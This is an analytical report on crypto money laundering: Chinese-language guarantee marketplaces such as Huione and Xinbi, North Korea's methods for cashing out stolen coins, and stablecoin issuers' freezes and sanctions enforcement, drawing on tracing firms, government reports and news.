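Deposits matter more for launderers than for most other sellers because a launderer's client may hand over the whole sum to be laundered, while someone who buys a fake website risks only its price. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* found that sellers of hacking tools usually deposited a few thousand USDT with Huione Guarantee, while launderers often deposited 20,000 to 70,000. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) describes a vendor that steals payment-card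 details and launders money, and that claimed to have 208,848 USDT on deposit with Xinbi. Most vendors on these platforms deposit between a few hundred and a thousand.

Even a large deposit may not cover all of the clients' losses. If ten clients each send 20,000 USDT on the same day to a launderer who has deposited 50,000, and the launderer disappears, the deposit will repay only a quarter of their money. Unless the marketplace holds the clients' money as well as the launderer's fee, clients still depend on the launderer wanting to stay in business, as a hawala dealer's customers do.

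Ratings and reviews give vendors a reputation to protect, and some vendors also post photographs of banknotes to show they can pay. These measures don't stop all cheating. The Tajin Group complained of trust problems with its earlier suppliers of payment cards.

The sources disagree about whether vendors use one marketplace or several. Recorded Future reports a strict rule that vendors may use only one at a time, and the Tajin Group stopped work on its previous platform in April 2026 before moving to Xinbi around May. Chainalysis looked at many vendors and found that most advertise on several marketplaces, so the Tajin Group's compliance is weak evidence that other vendors follow the rule. If most vendors do advertise on several, police achieve less by closing one marketplace, because vendors who already advertise elsewhere are less affected.

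Strangers no longer have to trust each other directly, but they have to trust the marketplace with their deposits, which its owners could keep or the authorities could seize.

### What Chainalysis counted

In January 2026, Chainalysis published a detailed study of Chinese-language launderers, which Asia Times republished. The company read vendors' posts, sorted the services into six types and measured the cryptocurrency entering wallets that it linked to each type. These wallets received $16.1 billion in 2025, or about $44 million a day. Chainalysis counted 1,799 active wallets, so each received roughly $9 million on average.

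Chainalysis estimated all known laundering on blockchains at more than $82 billion in 2025. The Chinese-language networks' $16.1 billion was about 20 per cent of that. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) describes this as their share over the past five years, but it matches the totals for 2025 alone. The $16.1 billion excludes the guarantee platforms' own receipts because Chainalysis treats the platforms as places to advertise and hold payments, with no control over the laundering.

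Outsiders cannot easily check these numbers. Chainalysis declined to detail its methodology, according to AML Intelligence (2026), and referred to its website, which mentions machine learning and forensic experts. Like other tracing firms' totals, Chainalysis's total may miss some wallets, and it may count some coins twice because launderers pass coins to one another, as the study shows.

Chainalysis could not tell the nationality of the "Chinese-language" mule operators from their posts, which are almost all in Mandarin and often mention banks in mainland China. FinCEN selected bank reports about Chinese passport holders for its $312 billion analysis, so the two studies cover different groups and their totals are not comparable.

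Chainalysis calculates that since 2020, money flowing into these networks has grown 7,325 times faster than money flowing into centralised exchanges from the same kinds of crime. The figure is so high mostly because the networks started small, and it does not show that they have replaced the exchanges.

Suppose a new service grows from $1 million to $1,001 million, while exchanges grow from $10 billion to $11 billion. Both add $1 billion, but the new service grows by 100,000 per cent and the exchanges by 10 per cent, so the new service grows "10,000 times faster". If it had started at $10 million and added the same $1 billion, it would have grown only 1,000 times faster.

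The growth multiple for the Chinese-language networks starts from a handful of known wallets, so finding a few more early ones could change it greatly but would barely affect the 20 per cent share for 2025. As with the cartels' wallets, better detection may explain some of the growth. The study gives a more useful measure of change for one crime, "pig butchering", in which scammers befriend victims before persuading them to invest. The networks now consistently launder more than 10 per cent of the money stolen this way, while the share going to centralised exchanges has steadily declined.

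### The six services

The table summarises what each type of vendor sells. The descriptions and the days come from Chainalysis, but it does not give the risks for every service, so some risk entries are inferences from how the service works.

| Service | What the customer gets | Who carries most of the risk | Who does the work | Days to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Running point" brokers | Use of accounts in other people's names | People who rent out their accounts | Mostly people | 843 |
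| Mule "motorcades" | Transfers through many accounts, or exchange between coins and fiat money | The mules | Mostly people | 1,277 |
| Informal OTC desks | Exchange without identity checks | The desk, and customers who receive tainted coins | People, at least for the fiat payment | 1,136 |
| "Black U" sellers | Tainted coins at a discount | The buyer | Mostly software | 236 |
| Gambling services | A way to pass money through bets, or tips on rigged results | The customer, though some vendors promise compensation | Software for payments, people for tips | Not yet reached |
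| Mixing and swapping | Coins that are harder to trace, or a different cryptocurrency | The customer, while the vendor holds the coins | Mostly software | 1,790 |

Each count of days starts with the first payment to any known wallet of that type and ends when the type as a whole had received $1 billion. The counts measure early growth, so they do not show which type is largest today. Black U sellers averaged about $4.2 million a day over their 236 days. A few large customers might account for much of that speed, since a single theft the size of Bybit's could supply more than $1 billion.

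**Running points.** Brokers recruit people to rent out bank accounts, payment apps or deposit addresses at large exchanges for moving criminals' money. They state in their advertisements that recruits will bear all legal consequences and financial losses if the authorities intervene. The bank's records show the recruit's name instead of the broker's, whereas Tian and Li used their own accounts.

The practice began mainly in online gambling and has spread to romance scams, thefts from exchanges and human trafficking. People in China who take part risk prosecution. Chinese authorities prosecuted 3,032 people in 2024 for laundering that involved cryptocurrency, according to AML Intelligence, though not all of them were account renters.

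A **motorcade** is a team of money mules who pass money through many accounts and wallets to hide its origin. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime describes motorcades as extensions of running point groups, which take a cut of the money they transfer. Motorcades also exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money and back by meeting customers, withdrawing banknotes from cash machines, or using payment apps and gift cards.

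The advertisements show that this work depends on having mules available. One operator accepted same-day requests only if mules were available, and charged an extra 30,000 renminbi, about $4,220, for long journeys. That surcharge is less than 1 per cent of the sum when moving $500,000, but 21 per cent when moving $20,000. Another vendor offered to coordinate teams in five African countries. The offer suggests that vendors expect demand well beyond China, though it does not prove that the teams exist.

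Informal OTC desks exchange coins and fiat money without checking customers' identities, including for people who want to get around China's currency controls. Many advertise "White U", meaning USDT with a supposedly clean history, and often charge more than the market rate for it. The premium may attract savers who do not want to handle stolen coins.

Chainalysis found that desks advertising White U regularly dealt with known launderers and had extensive links to Huione. This undermines the claim that the desks' coins are clean, though it does not show that every coin came from crime. A customer who pays extra for White U could still receive coins that an exchange later blocks.

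**Black U** vendors openly sell coins from hacks, scams and stolen wallets, sometimes at 10 to 20 per cent below the normal price, and the buyer takes on the risks that come with stolen coins. The thief who supplied the coins presumably receives less than the discounted price, since the vendor also needs a profit. The Chinese dealers in Los Angeles allegedly charged the Sinaloa cartel 2 per cent at most, which suggests that stolen coins are much harder to sell than dollar banknotes.

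Many Black U websites look almost identical apart from their names. Chainalysis thinks they may belong to one organisation or a coordinated network. Independent sellers could also have bought the same template, so the resemblance alone is not strong evidence of common ownership.

A launderer can deposit money on a betting site, withdraw it later and describe it as winnings. Gambling is legal in many places, and most of a site's customers may be ordinary gamblers. The study also covers insiders who sell tips on fixed results and promise compensation if the chosen numbers lose. Some of them sent their winnings on to Black U services and money mules on the blockchain, so a win was not always the last step in the laundering.

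A mixer combines many people's coins to make it harder to link deposits to withdrawals. A swapping service exchanges one cryptocurrency for another. Neither needs a bank account, because the customer starts and finishes with cryptocurrency. Mixing and swapping vendors took the longest to reach $1 billion, even though software can do the work, so automation alone does not explain why Black U sellers grew so fast.

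### Which steps still wait for a person

In the last quarter of 2025, Black U services cleared their largest transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes. Several let customers enter an amount and a destination address, and a program then makes the exchange without staff. Gambling sites also use automated payment systems to handle many deposits and withdrawals quickly.

Account renters and mules work much less regularly, because somebody has to notice each payment and send it on from a personal bank account or wallet. That person may be asleep, at work or waiting for instructions, so the delay between payments varies.

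All six types handled large transfers before small ones. The automated services have become faster at small transfers, while the manual services have improved less, probably because of labour costs. A program can process a $50 transfer for almost nothing, but a mule may spend as long on $50 as on $5,000.

The 1.6-minute average is for Chainalysis's largest category, which includes every transfer above $10,000, so it does not show that a vendor could sell $10 million of stolen coins in two minutes. It also covers only the time taken to move the coins. A buyer who wants fiat must then find someone to take the tainted coins, and that second exchange may take much longer.

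Chainalysis also compared the transfers into and out of each type of service. Black U services recorded 467 per cent more transactions below $100 going out than coming in, a sign that they split large amounts into many small ones. Mules and swapping services also split money, but to a lesser extent. OTC desks, running point brokers and gambling insiders mostly did the opposite, pooling many payments into fewer, larger ones. An OTC desk needs to do this to resell coins in bulk. Chainalysis suggests that investigators could use such patterns to work out what an unfamiliar wallet is for.

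The automated Black U services mostly operate outside guarantee platforms, while account rental and mule services make up much of what the platforms advertise. Speed may be part of the reason. A customer can test an automatic swap with a small amount and see the result within minutes. A mule may hold a client's money for longer and could keep it, so escrow and deposits are more useful to the mule's client.

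### How Huione grew, and how the United States cut it off

Huione Group began around 2014 as a currency exchange and later moved into finance, insurance and property. According to FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026), the group's businesses shared cryptocurrency wallets and other infrastructure, which made it hard to tell which one had handled a payment. Huione Guarantee ran the marketplace. Huione Pay exchanged cryptocurrency and ordinary money, operated eight branches in Cambodia, and had a licence from the country's central bank.

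Scammers could find a launderer on Huione's marketplace and keep the money in a Huione Pay wallet. Part of Huione Pay also sold its services on the marketplace, exchanging coins to help move the proceeds of scams. Robinson estimates that the marketplace handled at least $31 billion in total. Silk Road, the best-known early darknet market, handled $216 million. North Korean hackers also used Huione to launder stolen coins.

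Huione had prepared for trouble before the American authorities acted. In October 2024, after critical press reports, it renamed the marketplace Haowang Guarantee. In December it announced that it was buying a stake in Tudou Guarantee, a smaller marketplace. TRM Labs puts the stake at 30 per cent. According to Lawfare, Huione also launched its own stablecoin, which it claimed nobody could freeze.

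In May 2025 FinCEN named Huione a "primary money laundering concern", a legal finding that allows the US Treasury to restrict a foreign institution's access to American banks. The final rule, *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), followed in October and prohibits American financial institutions from keeping correspondent accounts for the group. Foreign banks use these accounts to make payments through American banks.

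The rule does not directly stop anyone from sending USDT to a Huione wallet, because that payment doesn't need an American bank. Telegram's response did more immediate damage to the marketplace. On 13 May 2025, within two weeks of the finding, Telegram removed channels belonging to Huione Guarantee and Xinbi. Huione announced that the marketplace would close.

### Where the vendors went

Vendors quickly found new places to trade. Huione directed them to Tudou, where daily receipts rose almost 70-fold, according to TRM Labs. Many vendors kept using the same wallets, which is good evidence that they were the same businesses. Lawfare reported only a 30 per cent increase in Tudou's users. Both figures could be right if a few large vendors brought most of the money. The 70-fold increase also started from a low base.

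Huione Guarantee still received about $30 million a day for a while, half its 2024 peak. Receipts at Huione Pay rose 50 per cent and then settled about 10 per cent above their previous level. Tudou had no wallet service, so the vendors who moved there still needed Huione Pay to store their money.

Xinbi returned to Telegram under the same name, and its daily receipts rose by almost 90 per cent. Elliptic later estimated that Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month, according to a Wired report cited in Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*. Huione's 2024 peak of $60 million a day would come to about $1.8 billion over a month. The figures come from different tracing firms, so the comparison is rough, but the trade had clearly survived the ban.

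Telegram let Xinbi's new channels stay. When asked, it said it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way to escape capital controls. Informal desks do serve people moving savings abroad, but Robinson found that Xinbi was almost entirely devoted to online scams. Merchants on such marketplaces have also sold electrified shackles of a kind that scam compounds use on trafficked workers.

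### Huione's successors in 2026

Huione Pay also reappeared under another name. Cambodia's central bank revoked its licence in March 2025. That June, a company called H-Pay received a licence, and by November its signs had replaced Huione Pay's at the headquarters and several branches. A Huione Pay hotline that was still working referred a journalist to H-Pay's app. At one scam compound where Huione Pay had kept a shop, H-Pay took over and the administrators made everyone inside use it for payments.

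By December, H-Pay's customers had started a bank run. A notice on the headquarters door offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan", which linked H-Pay to Huione more openly than its altered logo did. A marketplace's deposit can compensate a client cheated by one vendor, but it doesn't help people who kept their savings in H-Pay.

Tudou began closing its Telegram groups in January 2026, although its gambling business was still running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* links the closure to American and British sanctions, while Robinson's later account in RUSI points to pressure from Chinese law enforcement. Both could have contributed, because the sanctions and the Chinese campaign both targeted Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that the American authorities accuse of running scam centres.

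In April 2026 China obtained the extradition of Huione Group's chairman, Li Xiong, and the Cambodian central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence. Huione's ownership remains unclear in public documents. Chinese authorities call it a subsidiary of Prince Group, while FinCEN says one Cambodian citizen appears to own it.

American officials acted against the group again in June, when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of a cloud-computing account that had supported the marketplace (*Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group*). The marketplace had announced its closure a year earlier, so any customer or payment records in the account may now matter more than the lost computing capacity.

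At the same time, FinCEN proposed extending its rule to H-Pay and to any "successor entity" that takes over Huione's assets or business under a new name. Without such a clause, officials would have to amend the rule each time the group changed its name. To estimate the cost for banks, FinCEN assumed a 50 per cent chance each year that it would identify another successor, because it lacked good enough data for a forecast.

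### Xinbi loses Telegram

Xinbi gained most from its rivals' difficulties. TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) reports that Huione Guarantee's volumes had fallen by nearly 100 per cent, and Tudou's by about 74 per cent before Tudou shut. Xinbi's daily receipts nearly doubled between May and December 2025. By September 2026 its Telegram channels had 657,643 subscribers, though one person may subscribe to several channels.

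Xinbi had also prepared for losing access to Telegram. Around June 2025 it began moving merchants to an encrypted messaging app and launched its own payment wallet, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026). Britain sanctioned the marketplace in March 2026. On 9 September the United States sanctioned it too, along with the companies that developed the app and the wallet.

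This time the authorities acted against the channels, the payment systems and the money together. A court authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, and Telegram banned the marketplace. Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reports that the government also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets with Tether's help. Xinbi had recently handled about $35 million a day, so the seizure equalled a day and a half of its business. It was about 0.2 per cent of the $24 billion that Treasury says the marketplace had processed since 2022. TRM Labs estimates that total at one and a half times Treasury's figure.

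Xinbi's administrators complained to users about the frozen coins and said they would switch to a stablecoin that Elliptic considers harder to seize. Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make this very difficult. More than 4,600 vendors had been advertising on Xinbi a week before the seizure, and many will still have their customers' contact details. But the $12 million in two of the seized wallets came from accounts that Xinbi used to collect vendors' payments. A new marketplace would have to persuade those vendors that their money was safer there.

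## How North Korea turns stolen coins into money and goods, 2022 to 2026

North Korea has its own hackers, spies and diplomats, and it steals more cryptocurrency than any other known thief. But United Nations sanctions shut its banks out of most of the world's financial system, so it cannot sell the coins at a regulated exchange under its own name and needs brokers. Thieves with fewer resources are unlikely to manage easily without them.

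The most detailed public account is *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which represents 11 governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea. The report attributes to North Korea (the DPRK) thefts of at least $1.19 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports a Chainalysis estimate of about $2 billion for the whole of 2025, or 59 per cent of all stolen cryptocurrency. The monitoring team says it checked its findings against several sources, but many of the findings rest on unpublished government information, so outsiders cannot repeat the check.

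### From stolen tokens to a bank card

The team describes nine steps, which the hackers combine in different ways. The first seven keep the money in cryptocurrency. Hackers swap the stolen tokens for widely traded coins, sometimes mix them with other people's, move them between blockchains and store them in wallets they control. When they are ready to cash out, they may mix the coins again, then move them and exchange them for USDT.

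In the eighth step, the hackers send the USDT to an over-the-counter broker, usually in China, who keeps a cut and supplies fiat money separately. In the ninth, the money arrives, often in an account they control through a card from UnionPay, the main Chinese card network.

Hackers sometimes change coins through P2P traders with accounts at large exchanges, so people can be involved as early as the third step of this sequence, though software can also do that job. The eighth step requires a person because somebody has to hand over fiat money.

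The hackers store most of their coins as bitcoin and hold USDT only briefly. USDT's price is steadier, but they apparently worry more about having their coins frozen than about a fall in price. They can also wait years to launder what they steal. *A Focus On “Cashing Out”*, an article from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, cites a tracing firm's finding that in 2022 North Korea still held $170 million in unlaundered coins, some of them stolen in 2017.

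One theft failed well before the eighth step. In March 2024 a developer working on the online game Munchables stole ether worth $62.5 million. The thief was probably one of the many North Korean programmers who take remote jobs under false names. The coins were on a blockchain called Blast, and outside services for moving them to other blockchains accepted at most 3 ether at a time, so moving everything would have taken about 5,800 transfers. Blast's own service had no such limit but made users wait 14 days.

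The thieves cashed out $6,220 and returned the stolen coins the next day, after talks with Blast's creator. Chainalysis, which analysed the case for the monitoring team, thinks the thieves knew more about programming than about laundering. The 3-ether limit existed because this kind of service can pay out only the coins it has available on the other blockchain. Even the automated steps therefore depend on other people's money, which may run out when someone launders a large sum.

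### Sim Hyon Sop's brokers

North Korea also needs someone to find the brokers and tell them what to pay for, and American prosecutors say Sim Hyon Sop did this as a representative of its Foreign Trade Bank. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Wanted by the FBI for $7 million*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says he worked in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates and speaks English and Chinese. Ryu Hyun-woo, a North Korean diplomat who defected in 2019, recalled Sim describing how he moved money between shell companies and paid brokers to hide where it came from.

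The U.S. Department of Justice made the charges against Sim public in April 2023 in *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Representative Charged in Crypto Laundering Conspiracies*, and they remain allegations. Prosecutors say Sim wanted to use coins that hackers had stolen from exchanges to fund US dollar payments for goods. He sent instructions to someone using the online name "Jammy Chen", who recruited two OTC traders, Wu Huihui in mainland China and Cheng Hung Man in Hong Kong. The traders found front companies in Hong Kong to make the payments.

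The goods included tobacco and communications devices, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement of sanctions on Sim, Wu and Cheng, *Treasury Targets Actors Facilitating Illicit DPRK Financial Activity*. Owen and També (2026), in *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, list some of the payment recipients named in the indictment: a tobacco business in the UAE, a licensed tobacco manufacturer in Bulgaria, and two people with a bank in Thailand who received money for a communications device. To a bank, the payments would have looked like a Hong Kong company buying fairly ordinary goods.

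This arrangement involved at least four people before a supplier received any money, but the sum in the case is small. The Prohibited Transactions newsletter *Indictments and sanctions against NK FTB employee* puts it at about $800,000 between 2018 and 2021, all from one theft in December 2017. It names NiceHash, a Slovenian company that lost $75 million, as the suspected victim. If so, the case covers about 1 per cent of the stolen money.

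The Treasury says Wu converted millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency for North Korean hackers in 2021. Prosecutors also accuse him of making more than 1,500 unlicensed trades for American customers on a US exchange. He probably had many other clients, which would have made North Korea's trades harder to notice.

Sim also received wages from North Korean programmers abroad, whose employers had paid them in stablecoins, often without knowing whom they had hired. The Treasury says he had received tens of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency since September 2021, partly from this work. SecurityWeek reports a narrower allegation, that he laundered more than $15 million between August 2021 and March 2023. The authorities froze $7.74 million of it.

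North Korea had used front companies on a much larger scale to buy tobacco. In *United States v. Sim Hyon-Sop, et al*, a separate U.S. Department of Justice case, prosecutors say that Sim and others used them, along with false documents, to buy leaf for state-owned cigarette makers. American banks unknowingly processed at least 310 of the payments, worth about $74 million, which is more than 90 times the sum in the OTC traders' case. The department's summary does not mention cryptocurrency. Sim seems to have connected stolen coins to a purchasing system that already worked with ordinary money.

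In December 2024 the United States sanctioned two more of his helpers, Lu Huaying and Zhang Jian, both Chinese citizens living in the UAE. They used a front company called Green Alpine Trading and laundered millions of dollars (Radio Free Asia, *US sanctions 2 Chinese nationals over money laundering to support North Korea*, 2024). Lu exchanged coins for fiat money and used money mules. Zhang helped exchange the fiat money and acted as Sim's courier (The Daily Hodl, 2024).

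Lu did this work in 2022 and 2023, probably some of it after Sim had left the UAE. The UAE revoked Sim's visa in 2019, but the pandemic delayed his departure by almost three years. By April 2023 the Treasury believed he had moved to Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

The FBI is offering up to $7 million for information leading to Sim's arrest, and his whereabouts are unknown. China's foreign ministry told the Journal it was unaware of his activities. The monitoring team says its members have been giving China identifying details of Wu, Cheng and other traders since 2023, and that China has not indicated that it has acted on them. According to 38 North, Wu and Cheng were reportedly still converting stolen coins in October 2023, six months after the charges.

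North Korea would still have other bankers if Sim were arrested. More than 50 were working abroad in mid-2024, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. DL News reports that the United States sanctioned two others, who helped manage $5.3 million in cryptocurrency for First Credit Bank, another North Korean institution.

### Cashing out the Bybit theft

The Bybit theft of February 2025 was too large for a few brokers like Wu to handle. The monitoring team values it at $1.4 billion, slightly less than the $1.5 billion usually reported. The team thinks the theft's size forced North Korea to use more of its own people abroad and more outside launderers than it had needed for smaller thefts.

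Owen and També cite an estimate by ZeroShadow, a firm that investigates cryptocurrency thefts, that about 95 per cent of the stolen money passed through decentralised services, which are programs that exchange or move coins without a company holding them. These services pay out only cryptocurrency, and the same coins can pass through several of them before reaching a broker. Even if the estimate is correct, people could therefore have handled all of the final exchange out of cryptocurrency.

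ZeroShadow also found that networks of launderers, OTC brokers and P2P traders, many of them Chinese, worked around the clock to move and cash out the money. They split some of it into amounts as small as $30,000, so that having one frozen would not matter much. At that size, moving $1.4 billion would have taken nearly 47,000 transfers.

The monitoring team judged that North Korea had "likely" cashed out everything by September 2025, about seven months after the theft. At an even pace, that would be roughly $200 million a month, or less than $7 million a day. Coins had moved at about $100 million a day in the first phase. The real rate of conversion could have been higher, because the hackers may have finished before September or delayed some sales on purpose. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that exchanging coins for fiat money took much longer than moving them.

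The team identifies the route for only a small part of the money. A broker in Hong Kong had helped cash out more than $100 million by April 2025. A broker in Russia handled at least $60 million, though some of that came from other thefts. Together these sums equal about 11 per cent of the Bybit theft. A North Korean in Cambodia also moved coins so that they could be cashed out in Hong Kong and elsewhere. The published evidence does not show who exchanged most of the rest.

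The team lists 18 Chinese banks that North Koreans and their helpers have used for laundering and other business, but it does not trace the Bybit money to particular banks. The largest state banks handle most of this activity, but the list also includes small lenders such as Dandong Rural Commercial Bank. Owen and També note that eight of the banks on their version of the list served Tian and Li, the brokers who used accounts in their own names in 2018 and 2019.

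More recently, OTC brokers have paid into accounts in the names of other Chinese citizens, while the hackers control the UnionPay cards. One hacker had three cards from two banks, all in the same Chinese name. The team does not accuse any of the banks of knowing who was using the accounts.

### Shared launderers and rented identities

Owen and També's August 2026 paper for RUSI focuses on how coins are exchanged for fiat money. Between September and November 2025, they conducted 25 interviews with people at exchanges, banks, tracing and security firms, regulators and law-enforcement bodies. They also reviewed published documents, and Elliptic used its blockchain data to check and add to the interviewees' accounts.

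Their main finding is that North Korea increasingly relies on launderers who also work for other criminals. One investigator infers that the stolen coins have changed hands when they are mixed with the proceeds of "pig butchering" scams or reach addresses linked to Huione. Elliptic believes the handover often happens on the Bitcoin blockchain, because the pattern of transactions changes there. Both methods infer a sale from a change in behaviour, so they cannot show what the new owner paid.

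Elliptic also traced coins North Korea stole from the Indian exchange WazirX into private escrow deals on Huione Guarantee and Xinbi. The terms of these deals are unknown, but the other side may have paid cash. According to the monitoring team, a North Korean with close ties to the country's main intelligence agency worked with Huione Pay officials between 2022 and 2024 and regularly met at least one of them. The officials knew about his North Korean connections.

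38 North describes another shared launderer, a Russian in Argentina who received some of the coins from a North Korean theft in June 2022. He exchanged money for North Korea and other criminals through a network in Russia and Argentina. Police seized $15 million in cash from him but only about $121,000 in cryptocurrency from his wallets. Launderers who pay out fiat money need to keep a lot of it on hand.

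Launderers sometimes buy the stolen coins at a discount before converting them. Neither Owen and També nor 38 North gives the size of the discount. Even 10 per cent, the smallest discount that Black U sellers advertise, would have cost North Korea $140 million on the whole Bybit theft.

According to 38 North, such buyers settle through mirror payments, shipments of goods and informal cash networks, and the money usually ends up as Chinese yuan. The buyers use the yuan to pay for goods or send it to North Korean front companies. Underground bankers used the same methods to serve migrants and drug traffickers before cryptocurrency existed. If a buyer pays promptly, North Korea may have its money before the buyer resells the stolen coins, which makes it harder to say when a theft has been "cashed out".

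Launderers who use exchanges need accounts in other people's names. Interviewees said these people were mostly Filipino, Indonesian and Chinese, partly because identities from Southeast Asia are cheap enough to buy in large numbers. Some sell their login details and photographs once and then disappear. Others stay available to answer the exchange's questions, which costs the launderer more and leaves more evidence for the police.

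The second arrangement is worth paying for when an exchange makes surprise checks, such as asking the customer to copy gestures on camera. A buyer who cannot reach the account holder will fail such a check unless they can fake the video. In one case, a woman in the Philippines who had passed an exchange's identity checks in return for payment pressed the exchange to release frozen coins. In another, someone using an account in an Indonesian woman's name wrote a complaint in Korean.

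An employee of one exchange said that a single held payment could lead to 50 to 70 messages. Some were in such polished English that software might have written them. Software can write complaints, but the exchange may still ask to see the account holder's face. Mules are not entirely dependable either. Investigators say most want to stop once they learn they are working for North Korea.

Owen and També acknowledge that they cannot always distinguish North Korea's habits from those of its launderers. ZeroShadow's staff told them that Chinese criminal groups handled the Bybit money, and that the accounts were therefore probably the kind those groups prefer. An exchange that looks for "North Korean" accounts may really be looking for a Chinese launderer's customers. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and Owen and També describe at least one claim as an unverified opinion. The paper gives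 good evidence of what the interviewees have encountered but doesn't show how common each practice is.

### Paying in USDT instead

North Korea could avoid the brokers altogether if its suppliers accepted cryptocurrency. The monitoring team says North Korean officials have been trying to pay suppliers this way since at least 2023. They include staff of the 221 General Bureau, the country's main arms dealer. The team's report gives five examples.

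| Date | Deal in USDT | North Korea's side | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Fuel from Russia | Buyer | Tried to pay |
| 2024 | Several tonnes of gold for about $300 million | Seller | Tried to sell |
| Late 2024 | Portable anti-aircraft missiles for a buyer in Sudan, for more than $10 million | Seller | Had a contract, with no reported delivery or payment |
| January 2025 | Military radios, ground radar and similar equipment for a customer in Laos | Seller | Sold, with part of the price paid in USDT |
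| 2025 | An armoured vehicle for nearly $1 million | Buyer | Intended to pay |

Only the sale to the customer in Laos clearly went through, and North Korea was paid in USDT, which left it with more coins to spend or cash out. The two purchases would have put stolen coins to use, but the team does not say that either succeeded. The team's summary also mentions trade in copper, a material for munitions, but does not describe a particular deal.

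38 North repeats these examples and says North Korea will probably pay directly in cryptocurrency more often, to avoid the difficulties of cashing out. It reasons that USDT lets the country bypass banks and protects both sides from price swings. It adds that Iran is reportedly offering to sell weapons for digital currency and that North Korea will presumably do the same. The monitoring team notes that paying this way also avoids carrying banknotes across a border.

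These are good reasons for North Korea to want such deals, but weaker evidence that suppliers will agree to them. Iran is offering to accept cryptocurrency as payment, and North Korea was also the seller in three of the five examples. A country under sanctions has few ways to receive money, so it may accept coins that other sellers would refuse. A seller with a working bank account has less to gain from USDT, which the issuer might freeze.

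A supplier does not have to be under sanctions itself to accept cryptocurrency. Most of the Chinese makers of drug precursors in the blockchain study mentioned earlier took it. Successful purchases may also be missing from the list, since nobody has to report a payment between two private wallets. Purchases with cryptocurrency therefore seem likely to grow from their low base.

This trade would have to be very large to replace the brokers. The missiles and the armoured vehicle together were worth about $11 million, or 0.4 per cent of the $2.8 billion North Korea stole between January 2024 and September 2025. The price of the fuel is unknown, and the gold was another sale. A Russian fuel company that accepted USDT would probably have to sell the coins to a broker itself, and could charge North Korea more for the fuel to cover the cost.

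## Freezes, sanctions and tracing, 2020 to 2026

Suppliers who accept USDT and thieves who steal it both risk having Tether freeze it. On 29 October 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree (채, 2026). The FBI blamed North Korea. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, denied the accusation.

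Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026) says Tether and Circle, another stablecoin issuer, froze more than $2.38 billion the same day. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said they blocked it within roughly an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). If all of that money was stolen, the thieves lost about 38 per cent of what they took before they needed a broker.

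### How an issuer freezes coins

USDT is a program that records how many coins each address holds. Tether can add an address to a blacklist in that program, which blocks the address from sending USDT. The blacklist entries are public, and EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) used them to report a freeze on 9 November. All five entries appeared in the same batch of transactions.

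Tether can also destroy frozen coins and issue the same number to someone else, such as a victim. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, says Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025.

Adding an address takes seconds, so most of the delay comes from finding the right address and getting the issuer to act. Requests often come from the police, but sanctions can also prompt a freeze. In July 2026 Tether froze USDT in 131 wallets after the US Treasury updated its sanctions list, according to NewsBTC's *Tether Freezes USDT in 131 TRON Wallets Under Updated OFAC Sanctions* (2026). The wallets were on Tron, a blockchain many people use for USDT because its fees are low.

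Tether, Tron and TRM Labs also ran a joint unit called T3. TRON DAO's *$450 Million Frozen And Counting* gives the unit's last published total, from May 2026, and says T3 froze coins within 24 hours of police requests in several violent crimes and account takeovers. The companies dissolved T3 in August, "quietly" according to PYMNTS's *Tron, Tether and TRM Pivot to New Crypto Crime-Fighting Alliances* (2026). Unnamed insiders complained to Bloomberg of slow responses and poor coordination. Both accounts could be accurate, since the 24-hour cases were emergencies.

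In November Tether and Tron announced a successor in which Chainalysis replaces TRM Labs. The successor plans to look for criminal coins itself instead of waiting for victims to report a theft. 채 notes that it has no independently verified results yet.

Tether's own total is much larger than T3's. In April 2026 Tether reported $4.4 billion frozen across more than 2,300 cases, and American authorities accounted for about half of both the money and the cases, according to FXStreet (2026). By 12 November the total exceeded $7 billion. The Binance freeze probably explains much of the increase, though part of the money in that freeze was in Circle's coins.

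EMM Legal counts 4,858 addresses and over $2.24 billion frozen in twelve months, an average of about $460,000 per address. Only 3.6 per cent of blacklisted addresses have ever come off the list. The rate may be low because Tether rarely makes mistakes, or because owners find it hard to get them corrected.

### Coins that nobody can freeze

Bitcoin, ether, Monero and Tron's own coin, TRX, have no issuer who could blacklist an address. After the Binance theft, the hackers exchanged about $234 million of USDT for TRX, and Tether then froze the USDT left in two wallets. An exchange can still block coins like TRX if they reach an account there, but the thief can keep them in a private wallet indefinitely.

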